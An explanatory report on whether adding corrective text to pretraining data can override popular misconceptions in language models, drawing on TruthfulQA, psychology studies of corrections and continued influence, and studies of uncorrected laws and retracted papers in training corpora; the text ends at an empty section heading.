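# Can corrective text in pretraining data override widespread misconceptions?

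## How a model learns a misconception, and the case for correcting it with text

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents, its corpus, which contains popular errors, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis or that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model may repeat these errors when asked. Corrective text is text that developers add to the training data to replace such a false belief with a true one. Newspapers and health agencies try to correct people's beliefs in much the same way. This is difficult because corrections are usually rarer than the myth, and many of them repeat it.

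### What training rewards

Software first cuts the corpus into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model works through the corpus and at each position gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares this forecast with the token that the document actually has there and computes a penalty, the loss:

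loss = −ln p(next token | all the tokens before it)

The loss is smaller the more probability the model gave to the actual next token. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Models are often trained on hundreds of billions of words or more, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024).

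Suppose a forum post reads "if you keep cracking your knuckles you will get arthritis". A model that gave "arthritis" a probability of 0.8 incurs a loss of 0.22, and a model that gave it 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.30. The second model was closer to the medical truth, but its loss is about ten times larger, and the next update pushes it towards the myth. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the word in the text, not on whether the claim is true. When many documents continue the same words in different ways, the average loss is lowest when each continuation's probability equals its share of the documents. Frequency matching is therefore the natural first guess about what a model will learn from conflicting documents.

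The probability in the formula is conditional on all the preceding text, which complicates this. A model can get a low loss by predicting the myth in a forum post and the denial on a medical page headed "Common myths about joints". After pretraining, its answers therefore vary across contexts, and the answer a user sees depends partly on how the question is worded and what text comes before it.

For this reason, a model's "belief" here means only a measured preference for one factual answer over a rival, with no claim about inner experience. Jones and Bergen describe an unsettled dispute over whether language models can have beliefs in any fuller sense, but this definition does not depend on the outcome. Even the measured preference can be unstable. In *TruthEval*, Khatun and Brown (2024) put statements to Mistral-7B, a small open model, in five different wordings and found that it often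 contradicted itself. It agreed four times that the planets orbit the sun at the center of the solar system. When the user said they did not believe this, the model replied that the user was wrong and that the sun was not the center.

### Misconceptions and other kinds of error

Khatun and Brown define a misconception as a claim that is settled as false, that scientists have often debunked, and that most people still believe, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is the only human-made object visible from the Moon. They distinguish misconceptions from conspiracy theories, which a small group believes strongly, and from controversies, which have large numbers of people on each side. They concede that believers are hard to count. For training data, the number that matters is how many documents assert a claim, which may not match how many people believe it. A few prolific believers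 can write more web pages about a conspiracy theory than the general public writes about an error everyone takes for granted. In this report, a misconception is a false claim that many people believe and that many documents therefore assert.

Models also make errors that don't come from popular misconceptions. A village librarian's birth year may appear in one document or in none, so the model never learns it and guesses. Correcting that guess doesn't require overcoming a rival claim. A model whose corpus stops before September 2022 will name Elizabeth II as the British monarch, repeating documents that were right when people wrote them. Models also make calculation errors. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) report in *TruthfulQA* that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. No body of documents asserts the wrong product, and the error arose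 because the model had not learned multiplication well enough.

Better learning should fix slips but make misconceptions worse, because a model that predicts its corpus more accurately will also predict the corpus's errors more accurately. That idea was behind TruthfulQA, the test that most later discussion of the problem builds on.

### TruthfulQA and what its scores now mean

Lin and colleagues coined the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training distribution, so the training objective favors it. They wrote 817 questions meant to elicit such answers, in 38 categories including health, law and superstition. They got the first 437 by testing candidate questions on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently answered correctly. They used that experience to write the other 380, which they did not test on the model.

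Their standard of truthfulness was strict about false assertions but allowed a model to decline to answer, so "No comment" counted as truthful. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged care, was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, against 87% of the person's.

The paper became famous for finding that the largest models in a family were generally the least truthful. The biggest of the GPT-Neo/J models, an open family similar to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The team had filtered questions against GPT-3, so the trend might have reflected a quirk in how that model reacts to odd phrasing.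 Three checks count against this. GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend even though the questions weren't filtered against it, paraphrasing the questions barely changed the scores, and larger models did better when the team changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that subtler weaknesses, of meaning rather than form, were harder to rule out.

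*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update by the benchmark's creators, reports that the size trend has ended, even for base models (models that have had only pretraining), though this is less certain when base models write free answers. The most capable models were often the most truthful, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably near human level. Base models were well behind chat models of similar general ability, which the update attributes to post-training, the later stages in which developers train a model to behave as an assistant.

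TruthfulQA scores from 2026 are higher than those from 2021 but hard to compare with each other. Wizwand's *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA (Score)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, listed five open-weight models in May 2026, with scores from 73.41 for Qwen3-32B to 81.88 for Qwen3-235B. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues' *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reported that the best score on another public leaderboard that month was 66.9%. The test has different versions (free answers, several options, two options), and that alone could produce such a gap. Leading developers don't supply the missing comparison either. Axios' *Responsible AI's yardstick mess* (2024) reported that TruthfulQA was the most common test of responsible behavior that year, used by three of five leading developers. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) judged that it had failed to gain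 wide adoption, and the next edition, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), found that frontier developers still seldom publish results on tests of this sort.

Critics doubt that TruthfulQA scores measure resistance to misconceptions at all, and one complaint is that they mostly track general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined many ability tests into a single capability score per model and found a correlation of about 0.81 between that score and multiple-choice TruthfulQA. The 2025 update partly accepts this, on the grounds that a good score requires both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation". If every developer instilled that orientation, the remaining differences in scores would mostly reflect background knowledge.

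The other complaint is that models can use shortcuts to find the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, finetuned a small model on the new two-option version with the question hidden, and it picked the right answer 83% of the time. Some of that may reflect knowledge, since "you will get arthritis" looks doubtful even without its question, and Chandak and colleagues note that a model which does see the question need not take the shortcut. Namjoo and colleagues removed the ambiguity by not using a language model. Their classifier used six surface features of each answer, such as its length and the number of negations, and picked the true one 68.9% of the time. Negation was the most useful feature. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation,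 against 6% of the false ones.

TruthfulQA can mislead anyone testing corrective text, because corrections of myths very often begin with "no". A model that has only learned to deny whatever sounds like folklore will do well on the benchmark without having changed any particular belief. To show how this habit can fail, Namjoo and colleagues built 131 new pairs in which the false answer opened with a negation and hedged, while the true one was a plain assertion. A classifier trained on the full benchmark, using the internal representations of the model Llama-3.2-3B, chose correctly on only 26.7% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Training on a cleaned set of 476 pairs raised this to 45.0%, still no better than chance.

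There is also evidence, as *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes, that TruthfulQA has leaked into training data. Its reference answers correct the same myths it tests, so a leaked copy is itself corrective text. Models have improved on these questions since 2021, but corrections in the corpus could have had a large effect on that improvement or almost none.

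### The case for corrective text

Lin and colleagues thought it more promising to finetune with an objective other than imitating web text, and they did not propose adding corrections to the corpus. Corrective text keeps the imitation objective but changes the text the model imitates. Post-training evidently helps, so changing the training documents as well needs a justification. In *JT-Safe-V2*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue that post-training typically works as an outer layer of control on a finished model, while many reliability failures start earlier, in noisy web text and the next-token objective. They attach context to the training documents, including signals of how credible the source is. Their 35-billion-parameter model scored 81.57 on the list at Wizwand, against 79.9 for the same-sized Qwen3.5-35B. This is weak support, because the difference is under two points and the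 models differ in many other ways.

Corrective text comes in different forms, which carry different risks. A debunk restates the false claim and denies it, as in "Many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, but it is not." A plain true statement leaves the myth out, as in "Canberra is the capital of Australia." A demonstrated answer pairs a question with the right reply, so that the model sees the truth where a user would want it. Not every myth allows all three. A writer can name Canberra in place of Sydney, but the truth about cracking knuckles is that it does not cause arthritis. Explaining that gas in the joint fluid makes the noise does not rule out arthritis, so a denial is hard to avoid. TruthfulQA contains many myths of this kind. Namjoo and colleagues found the word "nothing" in 61 of its true answers and in none of the false ones.

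The argument that corrective text can override a widespread misconception then rests on four premises.

1. Corrections are present in the corpus. This is false if few people write debunks of the myth in question, or if the filters with which developers clean web text throw the debunks away. A developer can make the premise true by hand for a list of known myths, though not for myths that nobody has thought to list.

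2. Training on a correction works as a denial, lowering the model's preference for the myth. This is false if the model absorbs the link between knuckles and arthritis and loses the "not".

3. Corrections can outweigh the myth. This is false if the model's answer follows the raw number of documents on each side and the myth's lead is too large for any realistic amount of added text to close.

4. The corrected answer reaches later reasoning. This is false if the model answers correctly on a direct probe, a test that asks for the fact itself, and still relies on the myth in tasks that depend on the fact. People do something similar, in what psychologists call the continued influence effect.

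The second premise is the least obvious, because training on a debunk could strengthen the misconception. When a model trains on the sentence "It is a myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis," the loss is computed at every token, including the last word, so one effect is to make "arthritis" more probable after "cracking your knuckles causes". In principle the model can tie that increase to the opening words "It is a myth that", which would prevent any harm. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does so or whether some of the increase carries over to contexts without the opening. If much of it carries over, more debunks would make things worse, and success on the third premise would have to come from plain true statements and demonstrated answers.

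A failure of the fourth premise would be easy to miss, because TruthfulQA tests models only with direct questions. A model could pass the benchmark by denying, when asked, that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, but still advise a pianist who wants a routine to protect her joints to give up the habit because it might cause arthritis.

### Pretraining, continued pretraining and finetuning

Much of the evidence on these premises comes from outside pretraining. Properly testing a correction in pretraining requires training a model from scratch at least twice, with and without the correction, so most experiments start from an existing model instead. Continued pretraining trains that model further on new documents with the same next-token loss. Finetuning uses a much smaller set of chosen examples, often demonstrated answers, and commonly counts the loss only on the reply, so the model isn't trained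 to predict the question. Post-training usually includes finetuning and adds methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model learns from people's ratings of answers instead of imitating a text.

These shortcuts can make correction easier or harder than it would be in pretraining. In pretraining, a few corrective pages are scattered among a vast number of others, many of which repeat the myth. In the later stages, the correction comes last and may make up most of what the model sees, which favors the correction. But training on a narrow batch of new text tends to make a model lose some of what it knew, a problem that Feng and colleagues list among the main difficulties of continued pretraining at scale. A late correction also has to displace a myth that the model has already learned from thousands of documents, whereas an early one might have kept the model from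 learning it. Success in finetuning is therefore good evidence that a given kind of text can change a model's answer, but much weaker evidence of how many such pages a pretraining corpus would need.

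## What corrections do to people's beliefs

For decades, psychologists have tested human versions of two of the premises, that a correction works as a denial and that a corrected answer reaches later reasoning. A correction usually lowers people's belief in the myth, at least for a while, although psychologists once warned that it might strengthen that belief. Later reasoning is harder to correct. Even people who remember a correction often still draw conclusions from the claim it withdrew.

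### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment uses a story about a fire, which Wilkes and Leatherbarrow devised in 1988. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert built on it in a series of studies that led to a much-cited 1994 article. In an early study, *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), they gave 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse.

In the story, a fire captain suspects a short circuit in a closet. In the fifth message, the police report that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Other messages mention explosions and toxic fumes, which burning paint and gas would explain. In a second message, the police retract their claim and say the closet was actually empty. Some students read this retraction on the page right after the claim, and others read it near the end of the booklet. A control group read from the start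 that the closet was empty.

The students then summarized the story, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and answered a questionnaire. Ten questions were about facts and ten required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions. A scorer who did not know which booklet each student had read counted the inferences that fitted carelessly stored paint and gas. The control group averaged 1.3 of these. Students who had read the claim and its retraction averaged 3.5 if the retraction came late and 4.0 if it came immediately. More than 90% of them recalled the retraction, and excluding the rest did not change the pattern. This is the continued influence effect, in which people rely on a false claim in later reasoning after they have read and understood its correction.

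A direct question can miss the continued influence of a retracted claim. In a follow-up reported in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) asked students directly what was responsible for the fire. Only 13% named the paint and gas, although about 65% referred to them as real somewhere in their answers. Some of these students never saw a retraction, so the figures don't measure continued influence by themselves, but they show that the same people can answer direct and indirect questions very differently.

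### How much a retraction achieves

Simple retractions typically only halve the number of references to a false claim, compared with people who read the claim and no retraction, according to *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* (Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky, 2017). Results vary widely between experiments. In *The Implications of Corrections*, Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994) found an average of 4.05 paint-and-gas inferences without a retraction and 2.16 with one, a drop of close to half. But in Johnson and Seifert's two 1993 experiments, a bare retraction lowered the average only from 3.88 to 3.40 and from 4.32 to 4.14. Each group had only about twenty students, so much of the variation may be chance.

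The effect appeared again in a close replication, but it was smaller. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) reran the 1994 version online with 44 French speakers. Participants divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six inference questions, so someone with no idea would give the paint-and-gas answers about 15 points in total. The control group gave them 15.8, and the group that had read the claim and its retraction gave them 21.7. The gap was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 of the original experiment. Because there were so few participants, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.08 to 1.29.

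Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, also suggest a modest effect. Laurent and colleagues cite one from 2020, by Walter and Tukachinsky, as evidence that continued influence is generally small, and one from 2018, by Walter and Murphy, in which corrections produced a moderate fall in belief. So corrections work fairly well, and the famous early experiments probably overstate how much influence remains afterward. In Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang's *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), a detailed warning about the effect, given beforehand, made people rely less on the outdated claim, but some reliance remained.

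A 2019 replication by Connor Desai and Reimers is harder to interpret. Its control group never saw the original claim but did see a correction that mentioned the paint and gas. This group referred to the paint and gas as often as the group that saw both the claim and the correction. Perhaps the correction alone gave readers the idea. Or perhaps it completely undid the claim's effect in the other group, and the remaining references were guesses anyone might make about a warehouse fire. The experiment would have needed a group that read nothing about paint or gas to tell these explanations apart.

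### The advice not to repeat the myth

The worry that a correction could plant a myth comes from the illusory truth effect, a well-supported finding that people are more likely to believe a statement they have encountered before. Swire and colleagues describe an experiment in which DiFonzo and others showed people rumors about campus life up to nine times. Each repetition increased belief, but by less than the one before. A correction repeats the claim it denies, so it should also make the claim more familiar. If that familiarity increased belief more than the denial reduced it, people who read the correction would believe the myth more than if they had read nothing. Psychologists call this familiarity backfire.

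Familiarity backfire is easy to confuse with continued influence, since in both cases people still use a claim after its correction. In continued influence, the correction helps, but people still rely on the claim more than if they had never encountered it. Illusory truth can occur without any correction. Of the three, only familiarity backfire would make it better to leave a claim uncorrected.

The main evidence that repeating a myth in order to correct it can backfire came from an unpublished 2007 study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz. They gave some people a flyer of "myths vs. facts" about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, the readers mistook 15% of the myths for facts but only 2% of the facts for myths. They also had a less favorable attitude to the vaccine than people who had seen no flyer. The warning against repeating myths spread to guides for journalists and health educators. *Misinformation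 and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) includes a chart of good practice that advises communicators to avoid repeating the myth and to reinforce the correct facts instead.

Swire and colleagues considered this weak support. No one knows how many of the myths people would have believed without the flyer, so 15% could even be an improvement. The less favorable attitudes might have come from readers who already distrusted vaccines and resented being challenged. An earlier study by Skurnik's group found that older adults misremembered myths as facts more often after several retractions than after one. That study also had no uncorrected group, and all its health claims were true, including the ones it labeled false.

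Better-controlled studies mostly found the opposite. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) describes one by Cameron and colleagues that measured people's knowledge of the flu vaccine before they read anything and again a week later. Every format reduced misconceptions, but the myths-versus-facts format reduced them most and the format that left out the myths reduced them least. If models learned as people do, a developer would have reason to prefer text that debunks myths to text that only states facts.

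### New myths and a week's delay

The first encounter with a claim adds the most to its familiarity, so a correction might still do harm by introducing a myth to people who had never heard it. Ecker and colleagues tested this in three experiments with a total of 1,718 people. They used twelve claims that hardly anyone recognized, six true (such as "Scotland's national animal is the unicorn") and six false. Their fact-checks repeated each claim with the word "TRUE" or "FALSE" and no explanation, because an explanation would have made the correction easier to remember and backfire less likely.

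The key comparison is between people who had seen only the fact-checks, a week earlier, and people who had seen nothing. Participants first rated statements that followed from the claims without repeating them (the inference questions), then rated the claims themselves. The table gives average reliance on the false claims in the inference questions, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Experiment | Saw nothing | Saw only the correction, a week earlier |
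|---|---|---|
| First (371 people) | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| Second (939 people) | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| Third (408 people), easy side task | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| Third, hard side task | 5.11 | 5.08 |

In the first experiment, corrections seemed to backfire slightly, but only on the inference questions, not on belief in the claims themselves. This effect disappeared in the second experiment, which repeated the procedure with more people. In the third, participants had to memorize dot patterns while they read the fact-checks. Those who read corrections relied on the false claims less than people who had never heard them when the patterns were easy, but the corrections neither helped nor hurt when the patterns were hard. Across all three experiments, the inference scores were about nine times more likely if corrections made no difference than if they did.

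Ecker and colleagues concluded that the advice to avoid repeating a myth altogether was unwarranted. Two of the three researchers, Ecker and Lewandowsky, had helped write that advice. They still advise against repeating a myth more often than the correction requires.

In their second experiment, belief in the false claims was 3.65 among people tested right after reading the corrections, far below the 5.01 among people who had seen nothing, but this benefit was gone after a week. Affirmations of true claims held up much better. Belief in those claims was 5.56 immediately and 5.71 a week later, against 3.77 among people who had seen nothing. Familiarity and the memory of the fact-check both favor accepting a true claim, but they conflict when the claim is false, and familiarity fades more slowly. This is only weak evidence in favor of plain true statements, because none of the true claims had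 to displace a myth that people already believed.

### Backfire and unreliable questions

In a 2020 review, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer suggested that one reason backfire appeared in some experiments and not in others was unreliable measurement of belief. If a woman's rating of a claim varies randomly between 4 and 7 from week to week, and she happens to answer 4 before a correction and 7 after it, the experiment records a backfire. Averaging several questions greatly reduces this variation. Half of the 72 belief measures in the 31 studies they reviewed were single questions, but these accounted for 81% of the reported backfires and every reported familiarity backfire.

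In a 2022 follow-up, *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues tested the idea directly. They had 388 people in one experiment and 532 in another rate 21 false claims twice, three weeks apart. About half read corrections after the first rating. The others read none, so their ratings showed how much belief in each claim changed without a correction. No claim backfired more with a correction than without one. Apparent backfires were more common for claims with less stable ratings, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between a claim's reliability and its backfire rate. Novelty and proneness to illusory truth were also related to backfire, but they did not consistently explain more than reliability did.

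The vaccine backfire effect that Pluviano and colleagues reported in 2017 also did not replicate when measured more strictly. The replication, *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, asked several questions per outcome before the correction, right after it and a week later. Familiarity backfire may still occur in some settings, but nobody has found a reliable way to produce it in people.

### Why the false claim persists

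The students who read on the very next page that the closet was empty relied on the paint and gas as much as the other students did, though they had little time to conclude anything before the correction. Some of their inferences must therefore have come after it. So continued influence can't be due only to people drawing conclusions from a claim before its retraction and later failing to find them all.

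Johnson and Seifert proposed that readers build a mental model of what caused an event, and that a retraction removes the part that connects the rest. Readers told that the closet was empty have no other explanation for the explosions, so they still attribute them to the paint and gas. The 1993 experiments tested this against the simpler idea that any mention of paint and gas keeps them in mind. One group read that a store across the street sold paint and gas. Most of the group could recall that detail later, but the group averaged only 1.13 paint-and-gas inferences, compared with 3.40 for students who had read the claim about the closet and its retraction.

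In the second experiment, some students read after the retraction that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums, which suggested arson. This reduced paint-and-gas inferences to an average of 2.60, compared with 4.14 after a retraction alone. But these students still referred directly to the paint and gas 3.25 times on average, nearly as often as students given the retraction alone and far more than the 0.29 average for students who had never read about them.

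In selective retrieval accounts, a correction fails at the moment someone asks the question. A cue such as "toxic fumes" brings the familiar claim to mind automatically, but recalling that the claim was wrong takes effort. Swire and colleagues describe the correction as a "negation tag" on the stored claim, which a person can lose while the claim stays familiar. This explains why corrections fade within a week and why distraction weakens them. It also fits the finding that older adults, whose effortful recall is less efficient, retain corrections less well than affirmations. The warehouse students did remember the retraction when a question prompted them to, but this is consistent with the account because prompted recall is easier than thinking of the retraction unprompted while explaining an explosion.

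Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory offers a related explanation for the fading. People store the gist of what they read separately from the exact details, and they forget the details sooner. A vague sense that something flammable was in the closet can outlast the memory that the police retracted the claim. The theory explains losses over a week better than it explains the warehouse results, which appeared within a session of about fifty minutes.

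The integration account places the failure earlier, when people read a correction without connecting it to the claim it corrects. If so, repeating the myth alongside the correction should help people connect the two. In *Memory and belief updating following complete and partial reminders of fake news*, Kemp, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) showed people fake headlines and later reminded them of each one just before showing the accurate version. When people had seen a fake headline more often, repeating it in full worked better than leaving out the false detail and asking them to recall it. After fewer exposures, the partial reminder worked better. In every experiment, people did best when they could recollect both the fake headline and the fact that it had been wrong.

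Bush and colleagues treated a correction as a speech act, something a person says presumably for a reason. Paul Grice argued that listeners normally assume speakers say only what is relevant and what they have grounds to believe. If they hear that there was paint in the closet and then that the closet was empty, they wonder why anybody mentioned paint. Some students were therefore told how the mistake had come about. Those who read that a truckers' strike had held up an expected delivery of paint and gas made an average of 1.74 paint-and-gas inferences, and those who read that the cans in the closet had held coffee and soda made 1.85. Students who read only a bare retraction made 2.16. Those who read a more emphatic denial, stating that there had never been any paint or gas anywhere on the premises, made 3.16.

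These results are tentative. The emphatic denial did worse than the bare one, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the reported advantage of explanations comes from comparing them with both denials combined. Later work has still drawn on the idea. Autry and Duarte reported in 2021 that corrections could backfire when people had not seen the claim before. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* suggests that Autry and Duarte's corrections were odd things to say, which may have made readers suspicious, but it did not test this by varying how odd the corrections were.

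Most of these accounts suggest that a correction should include an explanation as well as a denial. An explanation can fill the causal gap left by the denial, make the correction easier to recall and show why people believed the claim. Swire and colleagues found that detailed explanations changed beliefs for longer than brief ones did. For knuckle-cracking, a sentence about gas in the joint fluid would give the reader another cause for the noise.

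### What carries over to a language model

The experimental method is the part of this psychology research that applies best to language models. To show that corrective text backfires in a model, researchers need to compare it with the same model trained without that text and ask several questions about each belief. Psychologists spent years studying a backfire effect that came largely from relying on single questions with unstable answers. Mistral-7B could produce spurious backfires in the same way, because it contradicted itself when researchers reworded a statement. Tests also need to include indirect questions, as the warehouse experiments did.

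The conversational findings transfer poorly to pretraining. A person who reads a correction wonders who wrote it and why, and may later remember where it came from. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to predict the words of the correction, whatever the writer's reasons were. A model can learn what "it is a myth that" signals, but it learns this as a regularity across many documents. It does not react to an emphatic denial as a person might, by taking offense or suspecting that the writer is trying to hide something.

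People can find a claim familiar and separately remember learning that it was false. A model may lack this safeguard, because pretraining leaves no separate record of reading a page. Training on a denial has to change the same weights that link knuckle cracking to arthritis for the model to retain it. The absence of familiarity backfire in people is therefore poor evidence that debunks are harmless as training data. The fading of corrections within a week also has no direct counterpart in models, because their weights change only during training. If training continues, later documents that repeat the myth could gradually weaken the correction.

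The amount and order of exposure also differ. Participants usually saw a false claim once or a few times and then its correction, whereas a model in pretraining can see thousands of copies of the claim with a few corrections scattered among them. The closest machine counterpart to a student who read the warehouse story is a trained model with the whole story, including the claim and its retraction, in its prompt. The model's weights don't change in that setting, so success there would be weak evidence that corrections work in pretraining.

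Supplying an alternative might help a model for a reason unrelated to causal gaps. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so when a training document puts "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is", raising its probability has to lower others. The loss pushes hardest against whichever wrong word the model had given the highest probability, so if that was "Sydney", its probability falls the most. The denial "the capital of Australia is not Sydney" trains the model to continue with "not" and gives it no other city to name. Myths with no true answer to replace the false one, like the one about arthritis, largely lack this advantage.

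## Whether corrections reach the training data

Official corrections are often missing from training data that contains the errors they correct. This is easy to check for laws, technical standards and scientific papers, because the error, the correction and its date are all on record. Debunks of popular myths are harder to count but are probably much better represented, at least for famous myths.

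### Corrected laws and retracted papers

When the European Union finds a mistake in a published law, it leaves the original unchanged and issues a corrigendum, a separate notice stating what the text should have said. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked whether these corrections had reached EurlexResources, a public collection of EU legal texts for training language models. Gracia searched the collection's copy of each law for the passages that a corrigendum had changed, and could distinguish the wrong wording from the right wording for 2,082 corrections in French, Italian or English. The collection still contained the wrong wording for 1,989 of these corrections, or 95.5%.

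EurlexResources holds laws as first published, so it is unsurprising that Gracia found no corrigendum among the 337,204 documents in three of its files. A developer who trains on it gets the errors without the corrections, and some of the errors matter. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope was the most debatable category, and without it the count falls to 20. For example, one correction to the French text of a directive changed the minimum period for keeping certain records from one year to two.

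The errors have also spread to ordinary web pages. Gracia found at least 124 of 1,764 corrected legal errors in the French and Italian parts of FineWeb-2, a large web corpus, nearly all of them on sites that the EU does not run. A sample of its English counterpart, FineWeb, contained at least 60 of 2,321 errors for which the editors of internet standards had published a verified correction. The corrected wording also appeared in a page crawled after someone had reported the error for only two of the 60. The standards result is fragile because it counts pages crawled after the error was reported, and a stricter rule based on the date of the correction's last update leaves only two errors.

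Gracia matched a list of 38,422 retracted papers against peS2o, the scientific part of an open training corpus called Dolma, and found about 12,200 of them there. In a checked sample of 145, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in peS2o, though news coverage in other parts of a model's training data may mention it. A retracted paper can also be accurate, since some are retracted for reasons such as plagiarism. The retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of the matches, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%.

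Newer papers can repeat a retracted finding. Of 397 retracted papers in a separate random sample, 212 were cited by work published at least a year after the retraction. Gracia tried to check how the later works used the retracted papers but could confirm only 24 citations, none of which mentioned the retraction.

The open model Olmo 3 trains on a new crawl of academic PDFs, which replaced peS2o. Its developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes removing spam, duplicates, personal information and badly formatted text from these PDFs, but doesn't mention checking for retractions. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) shows the 7-billion-parameter version confidently repeating a scientific claim that later work had invalidated, though a single example is little evidence of how often this happens.

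### What models answer about corrected texts

Gracia also wrote 59 questions whose answers depended on a serious correction to EU law and put them to five models (three from Mistral, plus Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B) without giving them any documents. More than half of the 295 answers matched neither the erroneous nor the corrected version of the law. Of the 127 that matched one version, 57 (45%) matched the erroneous one. Only one answer was an admission of ignorance.

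A model choosing at random between the two versions would be wrong about half the time, so an error rate of 45% doesn't show that the models had learned the errors. The uncertainty range is also wide, from 31% to 60%, because several models answered the same few questions. The error rate was 53% for corrections of scope and 32% for other corrections.

A second test showed the models both passages side by side and asked which one was correct and applied. They chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, and naming the law made no difference. They chose mostly by position, with the four larger models answering "B" in 82% to 95% of cases, whichever passage came second. When each passage carried its date and a label identifying it as the original text or the corrigendum, the models chose the corrected one 93% of the time. The rate was 99% to 100% for the four larger models and 65% for Mistral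 7B, the smallest.

The labels made the task easy because they nearly gave the answer away. The test does show that the larger models understand what a corrigendum is for, but without the labels they did not know which wording was the corrected one. Gracia recommends that dataset builders link each text to its correction so that they can drop, replace or flag the original. However, the study tested labels only in prompts, so it does not show whether models learn from labels in their training data.

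Gracia also tested whether the legal collection directly affects what models learn, by comparing a model trained on a larger legal corpus that includes EurlexResources with the general model it was built from. If the uncorrected laws had influenced it, the legal model should have preferred the wrong wording more often, and Gracia predicted a gap of at least five percentage points. The legal model preferred the wrong wording in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that the wrong answers came from the datasets it examined. One altered word in a long legal text, seen once or twice, may be too little for a model to learn from, in which case the missing corrigenda wouldn't have taught it much either.

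Gracia wrote down the questions, methods and predictions before each step and published the failures. Six quality checks failed. In the first check of the search behind the 95.5% figure, 24 of 30 randomly chosen cases were right. Gracia changed the search rule after seeing this result, and the new rule was right in all 30 cases of a fresh sample. An attempt to estimate how common the legal errors are on the web failed its check twice, so the study reports only a minimum count.

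One AI model, Claude, did all the reading and classifying, wrote the questions and judged the answers. A lawyer was supposed to review the severity ratings, but two other AI systems did it instead, and the only human reviewer was a law student who looked at the examples and a few of the answers. This reliance on AI judgment matters most for the claim that 46 of 100 errors were serious. It matters less for the finding that the old wording is still in the collection, which anyone can check against the published data. Gracia also co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measuring tool used in the study and sells to customers who share the study's concern about unreliable company knowledge, so an independent replication would be welcome.

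Three language models failed to recognize most retractions of widely discussed papers, which should be the easiest retractions to learn. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested them on 161 papers that had drawn unusual attention on social media and that journals had retracted before October 2023, well before the models' training cutoffs. Given each paper's title and abstract and asked whether it had been retracted, GPT OSS 120B answered no for 82% of the papers, Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B for 88%. When a model did recognize a retraction, its explanation was often wrong. For example, one model attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data, but according to the journal's notice, the paper did not accurately reflect where the materials came from or how the researchers had processed the data.

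All three models recognized the same 14 retractions. Independent guessing at their rates would have produced fewer than one such agreement, so the correct answers weren't lucky guesses. In a comparison set of papers still in good standing, only about 0.1% of usable answers wrongly reported a retraction. News of some retractions had therefore reached the models, and they had learned it.

The reason they missed the rest is less clear. News of a famous retraction had probably appeared in their training data several times, so a missing correction is not the obvious explanation. Thelwall suggests that the models may have lost this information, or stored it in a way that a title and abstract do not retrieve. The wording of the test may also have contributed. The models often justified a "no" on the grounds that the supplied text did not mention a retraction, so they seem to have treated the question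 as one about the abstract.

Knowing a paper's status is also different from knowing whether its claim is true. A model might not recognize the title of the 1998 paper that linked the MMR vaccine to autism but still say that the vaccine does not cause autism.

### How corrections and errors come apart

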